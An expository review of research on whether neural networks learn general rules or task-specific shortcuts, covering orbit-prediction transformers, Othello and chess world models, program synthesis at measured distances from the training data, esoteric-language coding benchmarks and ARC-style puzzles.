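The difficulty seems to lie in training the network rather than in what it can represent. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) notes that transformers can express chains of functions surprisingly easily, but many experiments have found such chains hard to learn by gradient descent. Mathematicians have recently proved this difficulty for one function, which determines whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. This supports the weaker half of Chollet's claim about step-by-step procedures, that a suitable network may exist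 that training can't find.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives a theoretical account of why intermediate steps help. It treats in-context learning as Bayesian selection among the tasks in the pre-training data. A task that never occurred there has a probability of zero, so the network can't select it. But if the network receives a plan that divides the task into familiar parts, it can select and carry out each part in turn. The errors add up. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, ten steps will all be right about 90% of the time.

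Tong and colleagues don't address how the network would find the plan. The successful networks didn't have to find one, because the input specified which functions to apply in Pruthi and colleagues' work and how to combine the parts in Lake and Baroni's. Yadlowsky and colleagues' network was not told that its examples came from a sum, so it had to discover the parts before it could add them. That is closer to what Roitblat means by finding a new description of a problem. The hypothesis-space reading therefore still holds, but only as a doubt about whether a network can work out for itself which parts to combine.

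### Abstract rules and habits about words

The infants who recognised ABA patterns in syllables they had never heard seemed to have learned a rule about positions rather than facts about sounds. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied when a network learns such a rule. They trained transformers with about 86 million weights on invented words. The right continuation of "ga ti ga, li na" is "li", because the sequence begins with an ABA pattern. The right continuation of "ga ti ti, li na" is "na", because it begins with an ABB pattern.

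To test whether a network represented the roles A and B separately from the words, the researchers took its internal activity at the third word, subtracted the average activity for one role and added the average for the other. They didn't change any words. If the network relies on an abstract role, it should then answer according to the other rule. The flip rate is the share of cases in which it does.

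| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 words, two rules | 0% |
| 100 words, two rules | 5% |
| 100 words, ten rules | 95% |
| 500 words or more, two rules | Close to 100% |

Li and Webb took these measurements when each network first reached 95% accuracy on ordinary test prompts. The networks with small vocabularies and only two rules reached that accuracy without using abstract roles.

Bias in the data had a similar effect. In some training sets, a fraction of the words appeared only as A or only as B. As this fraction rose from none to all, the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed near its maximum. The researchers then reversed the roles, so that words which had always been A were now B. Networks trained on fully biased data failed with a vocabulary of 100 words but succeeded with a much larger one, presumably because it was easier to learn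 one rule than the separate roles of thousands of words.

The design of the network mattered much less. Transformers still used abstract roles after Li and Webb removed features that seemed useful for doing so. Simpler networks also used them, even without attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate the words in its input to one another.

A larger network was not better at first either. With 50 words, by the time each network was accurate, one with half a million weights had a flip rate of 96% and one with 86 million had a flip rate of zero. The larger network eventually switched to abstract roles, after about 6.5 times as much training as it had needed to become accurate.

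These results give mixed support to the view that one training objective is too limited. Some transformers learned the rule and others learned habits about particular words, even though all had the same objective and the same accuracy on ordinary prompts. But more varied data, or much longer training, led to the abstract solution without any change to the objective.

The experiments used one example per prompt and at most ten rules, and the networks developed only some of the mechanisms that researchers have found in large language models. Because the task was so small, Li and Webb could also identify which regularities in the words a network might wrongly use in place of a rule, and design a test to detect this. That is much harder with ordinary text, where nobody has a list of such regularities.

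## Whether networks learn underlying laws or task-specific shortcuts

In simulated physics, researchers choose the law that generates the data, so they can check whether a network has learned it. Learning the law matters because it applies to more than the data it came from. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move along ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law covers tides, falling apples and spacecraft paths. A network that has learned only the ellipses could predict orbits just as well but would be of little use for the other problems.

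### Good orbits, wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer would learn underlying laws or task-specific shortcuts. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded every position at intervals of a week or six months. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position. The table shows the average squared error on solar systems not in its training data.

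| Prediction method | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orbit's average position | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| The last known position | 0.00012 | 0.00014 | 0.040 |
| Transformer | 0.000000019 | 0.000000016 | 0.000037 |

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A network that already represented masses and distances should need little further training to compute it. For our solar system, the researchers supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and based each prediction on the two most similar cases, did well with the same 1%.

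In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions.

| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| *True law* | *m₁m₂/r²* |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
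| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter under the true law, but distance has no effect in formulas 2, 3 and 5. The comparison method's predictions led to the true law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network with the same weights. If no short formula describes the network's predictions, the search may return a different poorly fitting formula for each sample. So the table is good evidence that the network did not use Newton's law, but weaker evidence about what it used instead.

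They also tested three general language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, the language model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Within one system the masses don't change, so the law reduces to k/r², and a single known value is enough to find k. Most of the predictions were still poor. Newton's law is in many textbooks, so this looks like a failure of model selection, like the one in the tumour experiments. The test was small, though, and newer systems that can run code to test formulas might do better.

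### Same state, same answer

The force test covers only one quantity. Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe, based on the idea that a learner's bias shows when it has to generalise from very little data.

A state is whatever determines what can happen next, such as the arrangement of the pieces in a board game. Different histories can lead to the same state. Suppose a counter starts at the left end of a line of five squares and, on each move, goes one square left, goes one square right or stays. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second square, so a network that has learned how the line works should treat them alike.

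The probe has four steps:

1. Label every state 0 or 1 at random, so that all histories leading to the same state share a label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled histories.
3. Have this copy label other histories.
4. Repeat with new random labels, for 100 datasets in all.

If m(x) is a copy's label for history x, the two scores are

respecting state = probability that m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ lead to the same state

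distinguishing state = 1 − probability that m(x) = m(x′) when they lead to different states

Both scores are needed, because a network that gives every history the same label respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish between states. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For orbits, where states vary continuously, they used a version that checks whether similar states get similar predictions. The orbit network did badly on this too, often treating very different states alike and similar states differently.

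They applied the probe to networks trained on the line of squares and on Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and flip any opposing discs they trap. After training on 20 million Othello games, the networks' top-ranked next move was legal at least 99% of the time. In each cell of the table, the first number is the score of a network that started the probe with random weights, and the second is the score of a network first trained on move sequences.

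| Network type | Line: respecting state | Line: distinguishing state | Othello: respecting state | Othello: distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
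| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the line task, training improved both scores for every network type except the transformer. The other four types read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running summary, which suits a task where each move updates one position. In Othello, training made all five types worse at telling boards apart.

Part of the reason is that the networks tended to group together boards with the same legal moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing two boards was 0.63 when their legal moves differed and 0.46 when they were the same. Training on next moves does less to make a network separate boards that allow the same moves.

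Some learning transferred even in networks with low probe scores. The researchers fine-tuned the networks to report which colour had more discs at each point in a game. The transformer trained on Othello moves got 4% of the answers wrong, compared with 25% for one that started from random weights. Probe scores predicted such gains only loosely. Of the five trained networks, the RNN was the best at distinguishing boards but the least accurate on this task and on two similar ones.

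### A board inside the network

Earlier work on Othello seemed to show the opposite. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on move sequences alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the researchers could read the whole board from the network's internal activity with a probe, a small program trained to decode one kind of information. When they altered that activity to flip a disc, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) adds that performance stayed high when the researchers withheld large parts of the tree of possible games, which is evidence against the network simply recalling games.

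A decoded board is weaker evidence on its own, because a probe can get many squares right just from which ones are occupied. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probe's accuracy with the accuracy possible without tracking flips. It finds the evidence for an internal board strongest when the probe classifies squares as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

These findings are compatible with the low probe scores. The altered discs show that Othello-GPT uses something like a board to choose its moves. The inductive bias probe is a stricter test because it checks whether a similar network still relies on the whole board after fine-tuning on a small, unrelated task.

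### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit network's failure to how its input data was represented. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of initially random numbers, so neighbouring bins started out as unrelated as distant ones. In the trained network, the best linear match between these lists and the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without an accurate map of positions, a network can't work out distances or a force that depends on them.

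In smaller experiments with sine waves, the quality of this map followed a simple law:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Here V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, adding more data eventually brought much smaller gains.

Entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem, but the network uses each prediction as input for the next, so small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training. With the best noise level, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tested.

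Even then, the network learned ellipses. The final change was to limit how many past positions it could use. In Newtonian mechanics two are enough, because

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × (Δt)²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity and Δt is the time between positions. Take a planet on a circle of radius 1, in units that make a equal to 1, with Δt = 0.2. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If it kept going in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 0.04 towards the centre, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

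The researchers then looked for forces and ellipses in the networks' internal activity. The table gives the R² of the best linear match.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Training one network can therefore produce an almost exact representation of a force that never appeared in its data. This refutes the strongest reading of the earlier result, that such training can only produce shortcuts. But people limited the network to two past positions because they already knew what kind of law to expect. Roitblat would count that choice as part of the human contribution. The training objective would not have led to the same choice, because networks given more past positions made better predictions.

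The limit also worked partly because the simulation was simple. Every star had the same mass, so a planet's position alone determined its acceleration. In the original experiment the stars' masses varied, and a network would need at least three positions, rather than two, to show how strongly the path bends and so reveal the star's mass. Liu and colleagues also tested only whether the force was present in the network, not whether the network could use it for a new task.

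Calling the ellipses a shortcut is a little unfair. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets, and Liu and colleagues simulated one planet at a time, so every orbit in both experiments was an ellipse. The training examples fitted Kepler's laws as well as Newton's, just as the four points in the earlier example fitted other rules as well as the square law. Three bodies of similar mass, or a spacecraft firing its engine, would move in ways that distinguish Newton's laws from Kepler's, but neither team trained on such cases.

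### Whether fine-tuning erased the law

The orbit network may also have learned more than the force test showed. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and compared several ways of obtaining the force, using 50 test sets from outside the training distribution.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
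| Linear formula applied to the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear formula applied to the frozen network's activity | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.05 | 82% |

Before fine-tuning, the network contained a fair amount of information about the force. Fine-tuning all its weights destroyed most of this information and reduced the information about speed and distance. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of our sun. This can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning still failed in the larger force test by Vafa and colleagues, which used stars of many masses.

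The frozen network does not contain Newton's law either. The readout's correlation of 0.91 means that it accounts for about 83% of the variation in force. The best short formula for the readout adds a separate term to 1/r², whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses. These results are about what one would expect from a network that had learned ellipses, since Liu and colleagues also found a partial match with the force in their network that had learned ellipses.

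The comparison shows that the result depends on how engineers adapt the network. If they freeze the weights and train only an adapter, the network may keep more of what it learned earlier. Full fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In a simulation of exploding stars, where none of the networks predicted well, the frozen readout correlated with the energy at only about 0.2, but full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71.

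### More data, more variety and larger networks

Internò and colleagues suggest that broad physical understanding can emerge from large and varied data without hand-picked constraints. Their experiments don't test this, because they didn't vary the amount or variety of the orbit data. Other work from 2026 varied the data in this way for chess and language.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026), 24 transformers learned chess from move sequences and then played against programs that always made legal moves. One opponent moved at random, and another looked for the move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The table shows the share of games in which networks with ordinary next-move training made an illegal move.

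| Random games in training | Random opponent | Hostile opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 95% | 99.6% |
| 2 million | 85% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 67% | 97.2% |

Twenty times as much data helped against the random opponent but hardly at all against the hostile one. None of the 24 networks followed the rules of chess reliably. The tests are demanding because one illegal move is enough to fail. A network that plays 99% of its moves legally will still make at least one illegal move in about 45% of games in which it moves 60 times. However, a network that had learned the rules exactly would never fail against any opponent.

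Balogh and Jelasity also trained the networks to predict all the legal moves in a position instead of the one move in the record. This came closer to teaching the rules directly, but after training on 10 million random games, these networks failed against the random opponent more often, in 87% of games. In most of the networks, the decoded board had no causal effect on the choice of moves, so Othello-GPT's internal board may not be typical.

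The results are more favourable for language. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 163 million weights and repeatedly tested them on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At first the networks chose the country that their training text mentioned more often. This shortcut works fairly well because larger countries tend to get more mentions. Next they favoured either the first or the last country named in the question. Only some went on to choose by size.

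Whether the networks learned the correct comparison depended on the amount of relevant data. Networks trained on ordinary text alone, or with correct comparisons making up 0.01% of the training data, kept using the position shortcut. At 0.1% they moved on to the correct comparison, and at 1% they skipped the position shortcut. Making all countries equally common in the training data weakened the first shortcut and sped up learning.

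The researchers supplied those extra comparisons, much as Liu and colleagues supplied the short context. But OLMo-2 32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights, went through the same three phases when trained on ordinary text, without added comparisons. This is the best evidence here that larger-scale training can replace a shortcut without such help. However, the task only involved comparing stored facts, which is much simpler than discovering a law of motion. Chan and colleagues also found that the phases a network reached depended on its size and on the question.

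The evidence is less clear for physical behaviour in video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a system trained on more than 2,000 hours of driving from around the world that generalised to driving datasets it had never trained on. But a network could generalise this widely to unfamiliar streets without having learned how forces act on a car. *World Models* (2026) reports that larger video networks trained on more data produce better footage, and that researchers still dispute whether the improvement comes from understanding physics or from better pattern matching.

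## Tests on material unlike the training data

The researchers who trained the chess and orbit networks generated the data themselves, so they could check whether a test case was new. That is rarely possible for language models, which train on much of the public internet. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, note that out-of-distribution data is hard to define for such networks. Even a new question may resemble thousands of older ones.

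### Rare cases and uncovered cases

Some test cases are rare in the training data, while others don't occur there at all. A very large dataset can still give a network plenty of practice on a rare case. For example, something that makes up one token in a billion would occur about 36,000 times in Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens. Success on a rare case is therefore weak evidence that a network can go beyond its data.

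It is hard to say which cases the training data doesn't cover. Almost every long sentence is new as an exact sequence of words, although its grammar and subject may be familiar. Anyone who claims that a test lies outside the training data has to say how the test differs from that data, and needs a way to measure the difference.

### Programs at a known distance

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, used a set of programs small enough to list in full. Each program is a formula in one variable, x, with at most six operations chosen from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. After removing duplicates and formulas without enough valid outputs, they had about 7 million programs. A small transformer received 1,000 input-output pairs from one program and had to write a formula that produced the same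 outputs.

The behavioural distance between two programs measures how much the shapes of the curves they draw differ, and the structural distance measures how much small fragments of their formulas differ. The programs x and x + x both draw a straight line, so their behavioural distance is zero after rescaling, but their structures differ.

The first experiment varied how often different programs occurred in training, without excluding any region. Each training set contained a million programs, which the researchers spread evenly over structures, over behaviours, or over both. The table shows the percentage of new programs that the networks solved at the first attempt.

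| Training programs | Test programs varied in both | Test programs varied in behaviour | Test programs varied in structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied in structure | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Varied in behaviour | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Varied in both | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |

Voigt and colleagues summarise this as a rise from about 10% to about 19% when the training data is more varied. That comparison uses the weaker of the two alternatives, since training on varied structures alone gave 15.5% on the first test. The last column is better evidence that variety helps, because the network with the most varied training slightly outperformed the structure specialist on the specialist's own kind of test. But it did worse on programs with varied behaviour, where the behaviour specialist solved 30.5%, far more than any other network.

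In the second experiment, the researchers trained networks only on programs from the 80% closest to the centre of the collection, then tested them on new programs from the same region and on programs from the outer 20%.

| Distance measured by | New programs from the inner region (%) | Programs from the outer region (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Structure | 18.8 | 13.0 |

The networks produced curves of a new shape as successfully as familiar ones when the formula had a familiar structure, but unfamiliar structure reduced their success rate by about 30%. They also failed on most programs from the inner region. Formulas from the outer region may be harder for reasons other than novelty, such as their length. Training a network on the whole range and testing it on the outer region would show how much of the difference comes from novelty.

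Larger networks did better in every test, but each gain of the same size required several times as much computation. The gap for new structures also widened. When the training and test distributions differed, the programs the networks solved were, on average, closer to a training program than those they failed. Voigt and colleagues call this "fuzzy behavioral retrieval" and suggest that much of the apparent reasoning of large language models works the same way, because internet-scale data contain a close match for almost any problem.

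These experiments don't test that guess about large networks, though it is plausible. The networks had at most eight layers and wrote each formula without intermediate reasoning. The lack of intermediate reasoning matters because Pruthi and colleagues found that writing down intermediate results could turn complete failure into near-perfect success.

### More deeply nested sentences

Models also have trouble with unfamiliar structure in language. SLOG, a 2023 successor to COGS, the sentence-translation test that Lake and Baroni used, has more sentence structures that do not occur in the training data. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) explains that the training data has up to two levels of nesting, such as one clause inside another, while the tests have three to twelve. On the parts that require new structures, transformers score 40.6%, and systems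 with built-in grammatical knowledge score 70.8%.

Wei considers this comparison misleading. A programmer could write all the rules into a compiler, and it would score 100% without any training. The benchmark score doesn't distinguish rules a system learned from rules people supplied, which is close to Roitblat's complaint about anthropogenic debt.

Wei also argues that a transformer cannot learn to handle every depth of nesting. We have to evaluate an expression such as "either both true and it is not the case that false or false" from the inside out. "Not false" is true, so "both true and true" is true, and so "either true or false" is true. Expressions can be nested without limit, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A fixed number of layers cannot evaluate expressions of every depth if two classes of problem, called TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. Most computer scientists assume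 that they are, but nobody has proved it.

Writing out intermediate steps gives a transformer more computing power. But Wei relies on a 2026 theorem by Kraus and colleagues showing that, under certain assumptions, even a transformer that writes such steps cannot learn a method that works for inputs of every length.

The argument concerns unlimited depth, so it can't explain why a network fails at depth three. People would also fail on deeply nested sentences. Wei notes that nesting in ordinary language rarely goes beyond five levels, and that people struggle with three clauses in the middle of one another. "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" has only two such clauses. By design, SLOG tests knowledge of the rules without allowing for human limits. A person with pencil and paper could handle deeper sentences. So could a network that wrote and ran a compiler, because the argument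 covers only a transformer working alone.

### Familiar problems in rarely used languages

For large networks, researchers can only estimate how unfamiliar a test is. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) set 80 problems, from adding two numbers to sorting lists and finding prime factors, and asked for solutions in five programming languages that hardly anyone writes in. Each language can express any computation that Python can. Companies have little reason to train networks on these languages, and GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, hosts few projects in them.

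| Language | What a program looks like | GitHub projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Symbols on a grid, read in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to functions, without variables | 25 | 1.2% |
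| Shakespeare | The script of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 on problems in rare programming languages. The prompt included documentation for the language, and a solution counted only if it passed six tests. In these languages, the networks solved only problems from the easiest 20. They could clearly apply the methods, since the four networks with listed Python results each solved at least 79 of the 80 problems in Python.

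Befunge-98 has the highest score of the five languages but fewer GitHub projects than Whitespace. The amount of available code therefore doesn't fully explain the scores, and the design of a language must matter too.

Adding three solved examples to the prompt hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but their detailed scores add up to five extra solutions in 2,000 attempts, or 0.25 points. Neither gain is distinguishable from chance. According to a conference abstract for *EsoLang-Bench*, examples mainly activate what a network learned in training. This agrees with Chollet's view of in-context learning.

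However, the three examples were among the 80 problems, so copying them would have given a score of 3.75%. In 20 of the 25 combinations of network and language, the score was lower. Unless the researchers removed an example when testing the network on the same problem, the networks failed even to copy a solution they had been shown. That would suggest they had trouble producing the required format. This is easy to believe for Whitespace, because the networks kept adding visible text when the prompt told them not to.

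Examples can help more when a language more closely resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra point to *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language derived from Python.

Access to an interpreter, the program that runs the code, helped more. After each attempt, the network received the expected output, the actual output and any error message, and could revise its program up to five times. GPT-5.4's score rose from 2.5% to 11.2% in Befunge-98 and from 2.5% to 6.2% in Brainfuck, but stayed at zero in Whitespace. Written criticism from a second copy of the network did not improve the scores further.

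### The same network with a workspace

A follow-up study from June 2026 had different results. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested six networks on problems from the same benchmark, in every language except Unlambda. Each network ran in a harness, the software around a trained network that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. According to the paper, the network could edit files, run programs and keep its work between attempts.

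*The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), a blog post about the study, gives these average scores across the four languages.

| Network | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% |

In the earlier test, GPT-5.4 scored no higher than 11.2% in any of these languages. The strongest agents now succeeded largely by metaprogramming, or writing a program that writes another program. For example, a Brainfuck program can print the letter H, whose character code is 72, using 72 plus signs followed by a full stop. It's easy to miscount the plus signs, but the short Python expression `"+" * 72 + "."` produces the whole program. With similar functions for copying, adding and comparing numbers, an agent can do most of its work in Python.

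When the researchers prohibited this strategy, performance in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 fell. Written advice about the strategy helped other agents little, while working helper code improved the middling ones but not the weakest, which still failed. Agents also use the strategy in languages that aren't deliberately strange. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, which compares agents in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, reports that they get around unfamiliar languages by prototyping in Python.

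These results are evidence against the claim that a trained network can change how it describes a problem only if its designers built in both descriptions. Instead of writing Brainfuck directly, the agents wrote Python that produces Brainfuck. But translating one programming language into another is a decades-old technique that is widely explained on the web. The agents may have recognised that a known method applied, which is model selection, without inventing anything. People also supplied the interpreter and the tests.

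### Missing notation or an unused method

The low scores in the first study might mean that the networks hadn't learned the notation, or that they couldn't use it to carry out a method they had already learned. Judging by the errors, the explanation seems to differ between languages. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of GPT-5.4's programs failed before running, as we would expect if it had not learned the notation. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most programs were valid, but many did the wrong thing.

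Sharma and Chopra think that the shortage of training data is the main cause. The follow-up suggests that neither explanation is enough for GPT-5.4. With the same weights, it could work out the notation and apply its methods when it was able to build and test programs in stages, but otherwise it had to write long, awkward code almost in one go. Both explanations remain possible for a network such as Kimi K2.5, which still failed on most problems.

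Sharma and Chopra suggest a better experiment, using an invented language whose syntax is as hard as that of a real one. Researchers could train copies of one network on different numbers of simple programs in this language, none of which use the methods needed for the test problems. They would then ask each copy to predict what short programs in the new language do, and to write programs using methods it already applies correctly in Python. If a copy did well at the first task but badly at the second, the problem would be in reusing the methods. If both scores rose together as training increased, not knowing the notation would better explain the difficulty. Adding a second invented language that was just Python with different keywords would show how much of the difficulty comes from awkward design.

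The original study has no human baseline. Someone who has never programmed would probably score close to zero. One of the researchers solved most of the problems in all five languages using only the documentation and an interpreter, but those conditions are closer to the follow-up than to the first test. An experienced programmer who was new to Brainfuck and couldn't run any code might also solve only the easiest problems. The networks' low scores are therefore little evidence that people generalise better.

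### Signs of unfamiliar input inside a network

Researchers can also measure novelty by looking at how a network responds internally. Suresh and colleagues trained a small language model (25 million weights) on simple children's stories with essentially no spelling mistakes, so text containing typos was outside its training distribution.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the first network's internal activity as a combination of features from a long list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea, and a familiar text needs only a few of them. When the researchers put a typo in every word, the number of active features rose by nearly 30%. They scored how unfamiliar a text was by combining the presence of unusual features with the amount of activity that the features couldn't account for. Fine-tuning on high-scoring texts left the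 network with a loss more than 3% lower than fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring tenth did. This suggests that the network has more to learn from high-scoring texts.

Typos also lowered the scores of larger networks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions contained a typo. The score of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%.

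The web is full of typos, however, so text like the altered questions was probably rare in these networks' training data rather than absent from it. GPT-4o mini lost about 7 points when 5% of the words had typos, but only 6 more when the share rose to 75%, so something other than the number of typos may explain part of the first drop. An internal measure of this kind can show that an input is unusual for a network, but not whether the network will answer it correctly.

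### Whether one unfamiliar test predicts another

If generalisation were one ability, a network that did unusually well on one unfamiliar test should also do well on others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight datasets in which the network has to decide whether one sentence implies another. For instance, "A woman is slicing bread" implies "A woman is preparing food", but not "A woman is eating breakfast".

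The researchers fine-tuned two families of language model, OPT and OLMo2, on a small number of examples from one dataset and tested them on the other seven. The table shows some results for the largest network in each family after fine-tuning on 128 examples from the SNLI dataset. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test set | OPT, 30 billion weights (%) | OLMo2, 32 billion weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (the training dataset) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
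| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

Both networks did very well on new examples from SNLI, and about equally well on MNLI. OPT did much better than OLMo2 on SciTail, but scored close to chance on WNLI and PAWS. OPT therefore appears to generalise better if the networks are tested only on SciTail, and OLMo2 if they are tested only on PAWS.

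Scores on unfamiliar tests may rise together because a network is getting better at the task in general. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues used partial correlation. At many points during training, they subtracted from each unfamiliar score the part predicted by the score on the familiar dataset, then checked whether what was left rose and fell together. Suppose a familiar score of 90% usually goes with 70% on one unfamiliar test and 60% on another. If a network with that familiar score gets 74% and 57%, it is 4 points above expectation on the first and 3 below on the second.

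Correlations between results on different test sets followed no consistent pattern. Results on the same two sets could be positively correlated for one network and negatively correlated for another, and larger networks did not show stronger correlations. With ordinary performance held constant, success on one unfamiliar test therefore did not reliably predict success on another.

The finding is narrower than the title might suggest, because Boglioni and colleagues studied only one kind of task and networks with no more than 32 billion weights. They could not rule out that the networks had met some of the test sets in pre-training. They also calculated their correlations across points within training runs, not across finished networks. In the raw scores, the largest network in each family usually did best on most of the test sets, so greater general ability may still bring broader improvement.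 But nobody can infer how a network will do on every other kind of unfamiliar material from one test, whether it uses planetary orbits, nested sentences or Brainfuck.

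## Learning new puzzles and games, alone and with added software

The surest way to give people and networks unfamiliar material is to invent it and keep it secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, does this with puzzles and games that require very little outside knowledge. Solvers need to understand, for example, that objects can move and collide, or that one shape can lie inside another, but they don't need any words, symbols or facts.

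### A new rule from a few examples

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of input and output grids. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The invented puzzle below is much smaller. R is red, B is blue, a dot is an empty cell and slashes separate the rows.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | `R.. / ... / ...` | `RRR / ... / ...` |
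| Example 2 | `... / ..B / ...` | `..B / ..B / ..B` |
| Example 3 | `... / ..R / ...` | `... / RRR / ...` |
| Test | `B.. / ... / ...` | ? |

After two examples, the rule might depend on position, with a cell in the top row filling its row and any other cell filling its column. Example 3 rules this out, because its cell is in the same place as the one in example 2 and only the colour differs. The simplest remaining rule is that red fills its row and blue fills its column, so the answer is `B.. / B.. / B..`. More complicated rules would also fit all three examples, just as the fourth-power curves fitted the four points, so the solver again needs to prefer simple rules.

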